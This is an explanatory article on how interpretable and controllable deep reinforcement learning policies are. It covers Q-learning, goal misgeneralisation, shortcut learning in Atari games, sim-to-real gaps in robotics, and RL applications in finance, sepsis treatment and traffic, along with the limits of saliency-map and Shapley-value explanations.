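# Interpretability and controllability of deep reinforcement learning policies

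## Policies, rewards and the meaning of interpretability and control

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns, by trial and error, to choose actions that earn reward. Engineers have used it to play Go and video games, move robot hands, steer high-altitude balloons and reduce the energy data centres use for cooling. The trained network, or policy, takes in an observation and outputs an action. A policy may perform very well even when its developers can neither explain why it picks one action over another nor change its behaviour predictably. Interpretability research addresses the first problem and controllability research the second. Much of the literature conflates the two, although they overlap less than one might expect.

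### The decision problem

Researchers usually model the problem as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in) and a set of actions. A transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a) gives a numerical reward for each step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

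In a simple example, a robot moves on a floor of six tiles, arranged in two rows of three. It starts at the bottom left, its charger is at the bottom right, and the tile between them is wet. The state is the robot's tile, and the actions are up, down, left and right. Transitions are deterministic. Each move succeeds unless a wall blocks it, in which case the robot stays where it is. Reaching the charger gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, stepping on the wet tile gives −0.1, and every other move gives 0.

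The return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, the two-step route through the water returns −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8, and the four-step dry route over the top row returns 0.9³ = 0.729. A policy π maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Under the best policy, moving right from the start has an action value of 0.8 and moving up has 0.729, so the robot goes through the water. If the penalty were 0.2, the value of moving right would drop to 0.7 and the robot would take the dry route.

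The robot knows none of these numbers at the outset. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates them from experience by nudging each entry of a table toward what the last step revealed:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Suppose every entry starts at zero, α is 0.5 and the penalty is still 0.1. After one crossing, the entry for moving right from the start is −0.05, because only water has followed that move so far, and the entry for moving right from the wet tile is 0.5. A second crossing raises the first entry to 0.15, as the effect of the charger moves back one step per visit. The finished table has twenty entries (five tiles on which the robot must still act, with four actions each), and anyone can read the policy from it.

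### What the neural network learns

Tables are unworkable when the state is an image. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents on colour images of 128 by 128 pixels, and no table could hold a row for every possible image of that size. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, a function with adjustable parameters that produces an output for any image, including images it was not trained on. The meaning of that output depends on the training method.

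A deep Q-network (DQN) outputs action values. Training samples past steps from a store of experience and reduces the squared gap between the network's estimate Q(s, a) and the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′). A separate copy of the network computes the Q-values in the target. A DQN has no separate policy, so the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. As Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, this restricts the method to problems with a manageable list of discrete actions.

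Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowering the probability of the rest. The adjustments are proportional to the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the expected return from state s before the agent chooses an action. In actor-critic methods, one component (the actor) learns the action probabilities and another (the critic) learns V. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method, also discourages large changes to the policy in a single update. After training, the agent needs only the actor. The critic's value estimates can be a misleading guide to the policy's goals, as an experiment described below demonstrates.

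### Four notions that come apart

A policy is interpretable if its own form lets a person follow how it picks an action. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats interpretability as a passive quality of a model and explainability as an active operation, usually performed after training, that gives some insight into a model nobody can read directly. The survey also distinguishes three kinds of interpretability. A model is simulatable if a person can work through it by hand, and decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense on its own. Algorithmic transparency means that people understand well how the training procedure behaves, for instance whether it converges. Model type alone does not determine interpretability, since a person may be unable to follow a very deep decision tree but able to follow a network with a handful of hidden units.

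A post-hoc explanation describes a trained policy without changing it. Definitions in this area are loose. Qing and colleagues cite one based on how well people understand a decision and another based on how consistently people can predict the model's result.

Prediction should be treated separately, though, because it can succeed without anyone understanding the policy. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, note that even full access to a policy is not enough to determine its future actions, because those depend on states that have not occurred yet. They trained a second network to forecast the next five moves of agents playing Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and counted a forecast as correct only if all five moves were right. For MuZero, an agent that plans by simulating moves in a learned model of the game,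 accuracy was 40% from the current state and action alone and 87% when the forecaster also received the agent's plan. For two agents without explicit plans, access to internal activations moderately improved forecasts of actions but did not improve forecasts of whether the agent would step on a blue tile, probably because the colour did not affect reward and was of no use to the networks.

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, defines controllability as the property of a system that allows a human or other controller to intervene in its functioning. The system must be able to represent its states to the controller, and to accept and execute instructions that change those states. Neither condition requires anyone to understand the system's inner workings, and according to the specification,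 controllability is expected to matter where full explainability or verifiable behaviour cannot be achieved. Reinforcement learning needs a somewhat wider definition because much of a policy's behaviour is shaped before deployment. Here, controllability means the degree to which people can make a policy behave in a specified way, during training or in use, with predictable results.

Interpretability, controllability, explanation and predictability can each occur without the other three. Suppose a walking robot runs on a short program with eight tuned constants. Anyone can compute its next action by hand, but the constants work only in combination, so an engineer who lowers one to shorten the stride may make the robot fall. Nobody can tell from the program where the robot will be in a minute if the ground is uneven. Now suppose a network with millions of weights drives a motor through a limiter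 that caps torque at a fixed value. The cap holds in every state even though nobody can read the network. A heat map of the pixels that most influenced a game-playing network's last move explains that move but doesn't help the viewer predict or change the next one. A caretaker who has watched a lift's learned controller for a month may know exactly where the lift will wait at night without knowing why or being able to change it.

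### What an explanation is about

Explanations also differ in scope and timing. A local explanation accounts for a single action, while a global one describes the whole policy. A built-in (or intrinsic) explanation comes with a policy that people can read directly, and a post-hoc explanation is produced after training. These distinctions come from work on classifiers, which make isolated judgements, and they don't account for the way an agent's actions form sequences.

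Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers and sorted them by what they explain and how. The target may be an action (why did the robot move up just now?), a sequence (which of its four moves mattered most for reaching the charger?) or the whole policy (does it ever enter the water?). The distinction between built-in and post-hoc methods falls under how they explain. The survey counts 176 works that address the policy, 90 the action and only 13 the sequence. Half of the policy-level works (88) produce a readable policy; 54 learn one directly, and 34 fit a surrogate policy, a simpler model that copies the opaque one. The rest summarise behaviour through selected examples, make the decision process easier to read, or offer visual tools.

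Saulières's totals are generous because they include methods that were designed to improve performance and became somewhat readable as a by-product. Of the 20 works on hierarchical policies, which break a task into sub-tasks, 12 set out to be interpretable. The sorting is also somewhat arbitrary, since a decision tree explains both single actions and the whole policy, but Saulières files it under the policy. No taxonomy is generally accepted, but this one is useful because it separates methods by what a user wants explained, which a label such as "explainable" doesn't specify.

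### Where opacity and poor control come from

Each number in the robot's table serves one purpose, whereas each weight in a network affects the response to many observations. If the network represents a property such as "the charger is to the right", it does so as a pattern across many units, not in a single weight. Brown and Young's maze agents, which are small by current standards, have 4.8 million parameters. Qing and colleagues describe tracing parameters one at a time and adding up the results as intractable.

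A second difficulty is that the reason for an action may lie many steps in the future. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a push may be a mistake because the box will get stuck in a corner many moves later. The action value combines all the expected future rewards into one number. In the example above, 0.729 is the correct value for moving up, but it doesn't reveal the dry route or the charger.

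Designers often have only the reward to work with, and it is a single number. They can't set how dry the robot should stay, only a penalty for getting wet that trades off against speed. The robot's route changes when the penalty passes 0.171 at γ = 0.9, or about 0.02 at γ = 0.99. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 for an unrelated reason, while leaving the penalty at 0.1, would therefore change the route too. These thresholds can be worked out on paper for six tiles, but in a task with a dozen reward terms and a neural network, people find out how the settings affect behavior by training the policy and observing it.

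A classifier learns from a fixed collection of examples, whereas an agent's experience depends on its current policy. A robot that settles early on the dry route stops visiting the wet tile, so any error in its estimates there remains. Training a network adds further instability. Updating a table changes one entry, but updating a network also shifts its output in states that had no part in the update. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that in a typical DQN run on Atari video games, a single update changes the preferred action in roughly 10% of all states. It also finds that these changes drive a good deal of exploration, so they are not purely harmful. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how unplanned changes in value estimates and in the policy feed into each other during training. An inspection of a policy in the middle of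 training therefore goes out of date quickly.

### Shortcuts and goal misgeneralisation

The remaining cause, and the most studied in its own right, is that several different rules may earn equal return in the training environment, and training reinforces whatever behaviour earns return there. For instance, agents trained on Pong can learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. This does not show in the score while the positions of the paddle and ball stay correlated.

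*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that stay competent in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal. Its main example is CoinRun, a platform game with a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Similarly, an agent trained in a maze with cheese in the upper right corner kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The reward in CoinRun was correct, and the agent scored poorly on it once the coin had moved, whereas under a badly written reward the unwanted behaviour scores well.

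It also differs from plain failure. To tell the two apart, the paper tests whether the observed path is more probable if the agent is pursuing some goal or if it is following a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid world, the test assigned a probability of goal-directedness above 0.999 to a policy that went to the old goal position, and about 0.07 to one that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in practice researchers judge by watching the agent.

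The CoinRun agent was trained with an actor-critic method, and its actor and critic learned different things. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, with or without a coin. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went through it on all 114 occasions. If the actor had shared the critic's target, it would have stopped beside the wall or turned back, so the critic's values did not correctly predict where the policy was heading.

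*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple argument for why training can produce a policy that pursues a substitute for the intended goal. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the substitute everywhere loses at most p on average, where p is the share of training levels in which the two goals require different behaviour. In practice, training stops within some margin ε of the optimum, so if p is no larger than ε, it may well stop at the wrong policy. This is consistent with the CoinRun results, where placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

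Their proposed remedy is to train the policy against an adversary that picks the levels with the greatest regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the policy's own. In theory, a policy within ε of the optimum for this objective loses at most ε on any mix of the available levels. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind resisted goal misgeneralisation better than standard training but did not always prevent it. The guarantee also assumes that the levels that expose misgeneralisation are available in training and that the reward is reliable in them, which are strong assumptions outside a simulator.

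It is harder to predict which substitute goal an agent will learn. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, which suggests that colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young tested far more agents and found that shape usually mattered more. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour, some on one goal and some on two in succession, and then offered each agent all 276 pairings of 24 objects. The preferences were consistent enough that one score per object predicted the preferred object in about 90% of pairs held out from the fitting. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted through the second, so retraining a policy on a new goal does not reliably remove the old one.

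Brown and Young then predicted such preferences using only the agents' training history. Their model tracks ten numbers, one per colour or shape, and simulates how training would change them. When fitted only to agents with one training stage, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, even though order had visible effects in individual cases. All the agents shared one architecture, one algorithm and one kind of maze, and the researchers trained each agent only once.

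## What makes the problem hard in games, robotics, finance, healthcare and transport

Most people who rely on a learned policy can't test it as freely as Brown and Young, who could build any maze they liked and run their agents in it as often as they wished. A robotics engineer can run millions of trials in a simulator but only a few dozen on the real robot. An investor has only one market history, and a hospital has records of treatments that doctors chose for their own reasons. A road authority worries most about very rare events. Users who can't test a policy thoroughly have a greater need for other ways to understand and restrain it.

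### Games

The people who want to understand policies that play video games are mostly researchers, who use games as a test bed, and studios that need computer-controlled characters to follow rules of behaviour. Failure in a game harms nobody and tests are easy to run, but researchers usually train and test an agent in exactly the same game, so the tests don't reveal any shortcut it has learned.

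In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on altered versions of Atari games that the agents had already mastered. Most of the alterations make the game easier or change only its appearance, because people also struggle with harder versions and an agent's failure on one would prove little. The games' source code is not public, so the researchers made the alterations by overwriting values in the console's memory while a game was running. The resulting suite, HackAtari, contains more than 224 variations on over 33 games.

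In the "lazy enemy" variation of Pong, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. Returning the ball is no harder, but an agent that learned to follow the opponent's paddle can no longer use it as a guide. The table gives the average of the middle half of scores for three common algorithms, before and after a change.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
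| Pong: opponent stands still | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Boxing: player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Star Gunner: enemy flyers static | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

In Freeway, the agent steers a chicken across a road. With the traffic at a standstill, the agent only has to move the chicken forward, but the DQN agent never got it across.

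Some of these changes also remove a source of points, such as punching enemies in Kangaroo. To check that the altered games were easier, Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 people, none of them chosen for gaming skill. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and one variation for 15 minutes each. Human scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, including Kangaroo, where players can still score by collecting fruit and reaching the young kangaroo. Scores fell slightly in Bank Heist and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed.

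The comparison with people is uneven because the agents had seen 200 million frames of a single version of a game, about 39 days of continuous play, whereas the human players brought a lifetime of other experience. A fall in score also doesn't always show that an agent relied on a shortcut. The Pong change removes one specific clue, but a recoloured boxer may simply produce pixels unlike any the network has processed. IMPALA's results don't fit the paper's title well, because it stayed above human level on average across the variations, although it lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games in the human study. It used a different network from the other agents, so the results can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the architecture.

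One proposed remedy is to give the policy a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels. Colour changes then have little effect. Blüml and colleagues tested several agents of this kind. Decision trees over object properties did best, losing less than 30% of their performance in 9 of the 15 games. Most changes to the gameplay still caused large losses.

Part of the trouble may be how the list describes position. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) point out that agents usually receive screen coordinates. An object five pixels to the player's right therefore produces a different input at every place on the screen, and the agent has to learn the same response repeatedly. The researchers subtracted the player's position and velocity from those of every object. On HackAtari variations, two types of network lost 30% and 62% of their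 performance with screen coordinates, but only 4% and 7% with relative ones. An agent trained on pixels also lost 7% in this test, far less than in the 2025 study, so the two studies' figures can't be compared directly. Relative coordinates showed an advantage over pixels when the researchers shifted the whole picture. The pixel agent lost 88% of its performance, while the agents with relative coordinates lost 5% or less.

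Relative coordinates depend on a person choosing the right reference object. In a game of tag, an agent made 22.4 catches per episode when positions were relative to itself and 0.7 when they were relative to an irrelevant moving object. The method also assumes perfect object detection.

In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules directly. PPO agents trained on 15 of these games still lost performance under most modifications, including simplifications. Training an agent from pixels on their system takes under an hour on one graphics processor, which makes it practical to find a shortcut the agent has learned, change the training and test again. They also warn that some modifications change the best strategy, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that the agent learned the wrong thing.

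### Robotics

Robot trials are slow, and a bad policy can break the robot or hurt someone, so engineers do most training in simulation. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes the difference between the simulator and the real world as many smaller gaps, each caused by a physical mechanism that the simulator reproduces imperfectly. Together, these gaps can severely reduce performance. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), an agent trained in simulation scored below 0.03 on two test systems with real-world components, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1.

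Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, measured the gap between simulation and hardware on eight tasks for a robot arm with a multi-fingered hand, such as lifting a cup, screwing in a light bulb and pushing a ball into a goal. The initial policies, trained on human demonstrations, succeeded in 37.8% of attempts on the robot. After further training by reinforcement learning in simulation, with no constraint keeping them close to the demonstrations, the policies succeeded in 61.8% of attempts in the simulator but only 17.8% on the robot.

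Some of the failures were dangerous. In the ball task, the policy struck the table hard with the hand and trapped the ball, which worked only because of how the simulator modelled contact. In the light bulb task, it twisted so hard that it pulled the stand off the table. Simulated scores also failed to rank the methods correctly. In the ball task, the unconstrained policy succeeded in 91.1% of simulated attempts and 20% of real ones, while the researchers' method, SCORE, succeeded in 50.4% and 60%, respectively.

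SCORE does not change the policy trained on demonstrations, which turns an observation and a random input into an action. Reinforcement learning only chooses the random input and adds a small correction to the resulting action, so the robot stays close to movements it could already make. Average success on the hardware rose to 89.9%, though each task had only 8 to 24 real trials, and one attempt could change a task's success rate by up to 12.5 points. The demonstrations limit what the method can achieve. The team could steer a bottle-grasping policy to pick up a carrot, raising success from 22% to 67%, but had no success with a cup-grasping policy that had never learned to pinch.

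A policy can also fail within the simulator when conditions change. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. *Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes one of them, RIPT-VLA, which starts from a model trained on demonstrations and improves it by reinforcement learning with a reward only for success. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that RIPT-VLA completed 97.5% of a standard set of simulated tasks, but 58.3% with the camera moved and 36.7% with the arm's starting position changed. The model it starts from fell by almost the same amounts, from 97.1% to 59.7% and 37.2%, so reinforcement learning apparently neither caused nor fixed the weakness.

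The same tests raise doubt about how well users can control such a robot, since they direct it mainly through written instructions. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, the starting model did about as well as before on one group of tasks and much worse only on the longest ones. When they replaced "alphabet soup" with "tomato sauce" in the instruction, success dropped nearly to zero, and the robot tended to carry on with the original object. The model's high score on the standard tasks had hidden how little the instruction influenced it.

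More recent models have made uneven progress. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a model, trained on demonstrations without reinforcement learning, that succeeds in 96.2% of cases when starting positions are changed but only 60.9% when the camera has been moved. The best competing model reaches about 76% on the camera test. Nobody can list every such change in advance, so engineers would at least like a warning before a robot fails. Some look for warning signs in the network's internal activations.

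### Finance

Portfolio managers have to justify a trading policy's trades to clients and risk officers. The policy's results are easy to record, but managers cannot tell from a loss alone whether the policy was wrong or unlucky.

In finance, it can take decades of returns to distinguish a good trading policy from a lucky one. Suppose a policy's true average return is 5% a year above cash, and its yearly returns have a standard deviation of 15%. After T years, the standard error of its average return is 15/√T per cent. The true average is therefore two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for ruling out luck, only after 36 years. Few market patterns last that long, and old data may describe a market with different participants and rules.

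Searching through many policies makes it more likely that a worthless one will look profitable. Suppose a firm trains 100 independent policies whose true average return is zero, and tests each on nine years of prices. If the standard error is 5% a year, the best policy will typically appear to earn about 12.5% a year, which is 2.5 standard errors above zero. Developers using reinforcement learning are prone to this kind of search because training runs differ with the random seed and they try many settings.

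Placing orders is an easier problem than picking investments, and engineers at JPMorgan have described using reinforcement learning for it. The policy splits a large order into small ones and decides when and at what price to offer each. A policy that reconsiders every second makes 3,600 decisions an hour, and its trading costs are clear within the day. The difficulty is in the simulator, because recorded prices don't show how other traders would have responded to the policy's orders. A simulator that only replays those prices lets the policy sell any quantity at the recorded price. A policy that exploits this resembles Yu and colleagues' robot hitting the table, but the damage is hard to notice because it consists of slightly worse prices on thousands of trades.

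If a manager can read the policy and see that it buys after three days of rising prices, she can ask whether there is any economic reason for that rule to work. The answer is evidence that nine years of returns can't supply. The rule may still be worthless even if the explanation describes it accurately. Limits on the policy's behavior are easier to guarantee. A cap on position size holds whatever the policy has learned, and some developers also fix an investor's preferences before training so that the policy can't drift away from them.

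### Healthcare

Doctors cannot let a policy learn by trial and error on patients. The most studied case is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure often collapses. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when.

In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues presented the AI Clinician, which learned a dosing policy from intensive-care records. It used a table of action values instead of a deep network. A clustering algorithm sorted patients' conditions into 750 states, each with 25 possible actions that combined one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels, so the table had 18,750 entries. Anyone could look up an entry, but the table was less interpretable than its form suggests because a cluster computed from dozens of measurements has no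 obvious clinical meaning.

Deep reinforcement learning versions used the same approach without the clusters. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes one by Raghu and colleagues, a variant of the deep Q-network. It takes in demographics, laboratory values and vital signs, and chooses among 25 dose combinations of the same kind. The reward comes at the end of the patient's record and is positive if the patient survived.

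A policy that recommends doses is much harder to judge than a forecast. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* cites an early model that predicted patients' fluid needs on their second day in intensive care with 77.8% accuracy, and researchers could check each prediction against what happened. When a policy recommends a dose that the patient did not receive, nobody knows what that dose would have done.

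Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate the return of one policy from data that another policy produced. A common method is importance sampling, which reweights each patient's outcome by how much more likely the new policy was than the doctors to choose the treatments in the record:

w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π is the new policy, b is the doctors' behaviour, which the researchers must also estimate, and the product runs over all the treatment decisions. The new policy's estimated value is the weighted average of the returns, Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where Gᵢ is patient i's return.

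If the policy always picks a single dose, a patient counts toward the estimate only if the doctors gave exactly that dose at every decision. If doctors chose the policy's dose half the time, independently at each of ten decisions, an average of one patient in 1,024 would count. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* (Drudi, Mollura and colleagues, 2024) used 20,496 admissions, so on these assumptions the estimate would rest on about 20 of them. If the doctors agreed with the policy only 30% of the time, the expected number would be less than one. Researchers can let the policy occasionally pick other doses, but they are then evaluating a somewhat different policy.

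Another common check plots mortality against the gap between the recommended dose and the dose given. Raghu and colleagues found mortality lowest where there was no gap, and *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine* reports the same pattern for a fluid-dosing policy by Su and colleagues. This is weak evidence that a policy is good, because the pattern can appear even when the drug has no effect. For example, doctors might give such a drug in a dose of 1 to mild cases, of whom 5% die, and in a dose of 4 to severe cases, of whom 40% die. If a policy recommends a dose of 1 for everyone, mortality will be 5% where doctors agreed with it and 40% where they did not.

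This is an example of confounding, in which something that influenced the doctors' choices also influenced the outcome. Researchers can adjust for severity if it is in the records, but not for a reason that nobody wrote down. The agents in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Doctors had given them in only about 40% of such states, and the share dropped quickly in the last ten hours. The recommendation stayed the same when the researchers changed the training algorithm, the sampling of experience and the way they combined several networks, so it is unlikely to be an accident of training. But the doctors may have been withdrawing treatment they considered futile, and every algorithm trained on the same records would miss that.

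Omer Gottesman and colleagues, including several of the AI Clinician's developers, published guidelines in 2019 that turn these criticisms into questions: whether the algorithm has every variable that influenced the doctors, how many patients effectively support the estimate, and whether the policy would behave as intended in future patients. Later work has tended to leave the last question unanswered. The editorial that discusses Su and colleagues' policy considers its clinical use limited because nobody had tested it prospectively, on new patients. *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* reports that its policy was associated with lower mortality than the doctors' own, but calls for validation on outside data before any bedside evaluation.

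Recent work has turned to the narrower question of when to start vasopressin, a second-line vasopressor. *Timing of vasopressin initiation and mortality in patients with septic shock* (Xu, Cai and Zheng, 2023) describes the best time as uncertain. In 2025 the OVISS study used reinforcement learning to derive a rule for this decision. The rule would have started vasopressin in more patients than doctors did, and at lower doses of the first-line drug noradrenaline. Patients whose treatment matched the rule died less often. A doctor can follow a single start-or-wait recommendation more easily than a stream of doses, and a trial could test it directly. But the evidence so far comes from patient records, and unrecorded reasons for starting early or late could distort it.

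### Transport

Researchers can test learned transport policies in real traffic, but ordinary traffic contains few of the situations that matter most. In November 2022 the CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities and industry partners, put 100 cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville with controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The controllers adjusted the cars' cruise control to smooth out stop-and-go waves, while a human driver sat in each car. An experiment of that size can measure traffic flow and fuel use but is far too small to measure the effect on deaths.

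If a fleet drives n miles without a fatal crash, the upper 95% confidence limit on its fatality rate is roughly 3/n per mile. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take nearly 14 years to cover that distance. Retraining the policy changes its behaviour in ways that are hard to predict, so strictly speaking the count should then restart. Developers can simulate rare events, but only those they have thought of, and the simulated pedestrians and drivers may not react as real ones do.

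The problem is milder for traffic signals. City engineers are responsible for the timings and have to explain them to residents, and they can't close a junction for a month of trial and error. Hardware in the signal cabinets already prevents conflicting green lights, whatever the controller outputs, but a policy can still behave badly within the permitted range. If the reward is negative total waiting time, a policy can get a high return by holding one car on a side street at red while traffic flows on a busy main road. The average delay stays low, so the engineer learns of the fault from the driver. A maximum red time fixes that case, but it doesn't help when a burst water pipe diverts the main road's traffic down the side street in a pattern that never occurred in training.

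## Explaining decisions and behaviour after training

If a learned traffic-signal controller keeps a driver waiting at red for ten minutes, the responsible engineer needs to find out why. Some post-hoc methods identify the inputs that affected the decision, and others list the rewards each available action would bring. A few describe recurring patterns of behaviour rather than single decisions. All of these explanations are claims about the policy that can sound convincing and still be wrong, so it is important to know what experiment could refute them.

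### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map that shows which parts of an image most affect a network's output. Gradient methods compute it by differentiating the output with respect to every pixel. This is fast, but it measures the effect of tiny pixel changes that may not match anything that could happen in the game. The maps are also often hard to read. Perturbation methods alter one patch of the image at a time and record how much the output changes.

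Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, altered each patch by blurring it. They made a blurred copy B of a frame I and blended it into the original around a chosen point:

I′ = I(1 − M) + BM

The mask M is largest at the chosen point and fades away from it. The saliency of the point is

S = ½ ‖z(I) − z(I′)‖²

where z is the list of raw scores the network gives the actions before it turns them into probabilities. Suppose that blurring the ball in Pong changes the scores for up, stay and down from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 1). The saliency at the ball is then ½(1 + 0 + 1) = 1. Repeating this at every fifth pixel in each direction produces the map. A simpler option is to cover the patch with a grey square, but the square adds an edge and a colour that the network may react to.

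Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, the researchers thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But as the ball approached, the saliency map highlighted the agent's own paddle and little else, not even the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had instead learned a precise series of moves that works because the game is deterministic. That may be right, but the map doesn't establish it, because the network had a memory of earlier frames and the researchers blurred only the current one. If the network could work out the ball's position from memory, blurring the ball would change little even if the agent relied on it.

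Greydanus and colleagues checked their saliency method with a cue they knew to be important. They trained agents to imitate an expert and added pixels at the top of the frame that encoded the expert's most likely action. Control agents saw random values in the same place. Nobody could tell the two groups apart by how they played, but the saliency maps clearly distinguished them. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that this is the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps. It shows that the method can find a simple, powerful cue, but not that a map can reveal an agent's strategy.

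In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 used saliency maps to make claims about agents, 46 in total. Forty of the claims sought to explain the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test. For example, one paper stated that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would count against that.

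Atrey and colleagues recommend splitting each claim into the salient objects, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the resulting behaviour. A researcher can then change the objects in the game itself and see whether the saliency and the behaviour respond as the claim implies. They tested three claims this way, using versions of two Atari games whose internal state they could edit.

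In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the tunnel is bright on the saliency map. If the agent is aiming at tunnels, a tunnel should stay salient when it moves. When researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

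The other two claims concerned Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers reset the score at intervals, randomised it, froze it or made it count down. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. Enemies also seemed more salient when they were close, as if the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, the correlation was between −0.06 and 0.04.

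The experiments supported none of the three explanations. Altering the score did harm the agent's play, so the maps were accurate in showing that the network used it. The Breakout result also does not rule out a narrower rule, such as aiming at tunnels only on one side of the screen. If the agent followed such a rule, the original map would still be accurate even though the general claim was false.

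Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses. In Greydanus and colleagues' work on Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the maps for weak agents were dark around the ghosts. This led the researchers to examine the reward, and they found that the agent received no penalty when a ghost caught it, which anyone can confirm without the map. More recently, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses quantitative saliency maps to study patterns in agents' attention systematically. It cites an earlier finding that PPO agents' saliency on Atari games moved closer to human gaze as their performance improved. Agreement with human gaze does not prove that a map is correct, though, because a network may use an image quite differently from a person.

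Explanations of a network's decisions are hard to check because nobody knows the true reasons for those decisions. Maier and colleagues have built a test system in which the true causes are known. They rewrote the Atari console as a differentiable program that exactly matches the reference emulator's memory and screen on 64 games. Since every step from joystick to pixel is known, researchers can check whether a gradient-based explanation finds the real cause. Maier and colleagues have so far demonstrated this for the path from the joystick to the screen. An explanation method that works on the console could still fail on a trained policy, but failure on the console would be a good reason to distrust it.

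### Shapley values

When a policy's inputs have names, such as distance and speed, an explanation can give each one a share of the credit for a decision. Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members, are a popular way to do this. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

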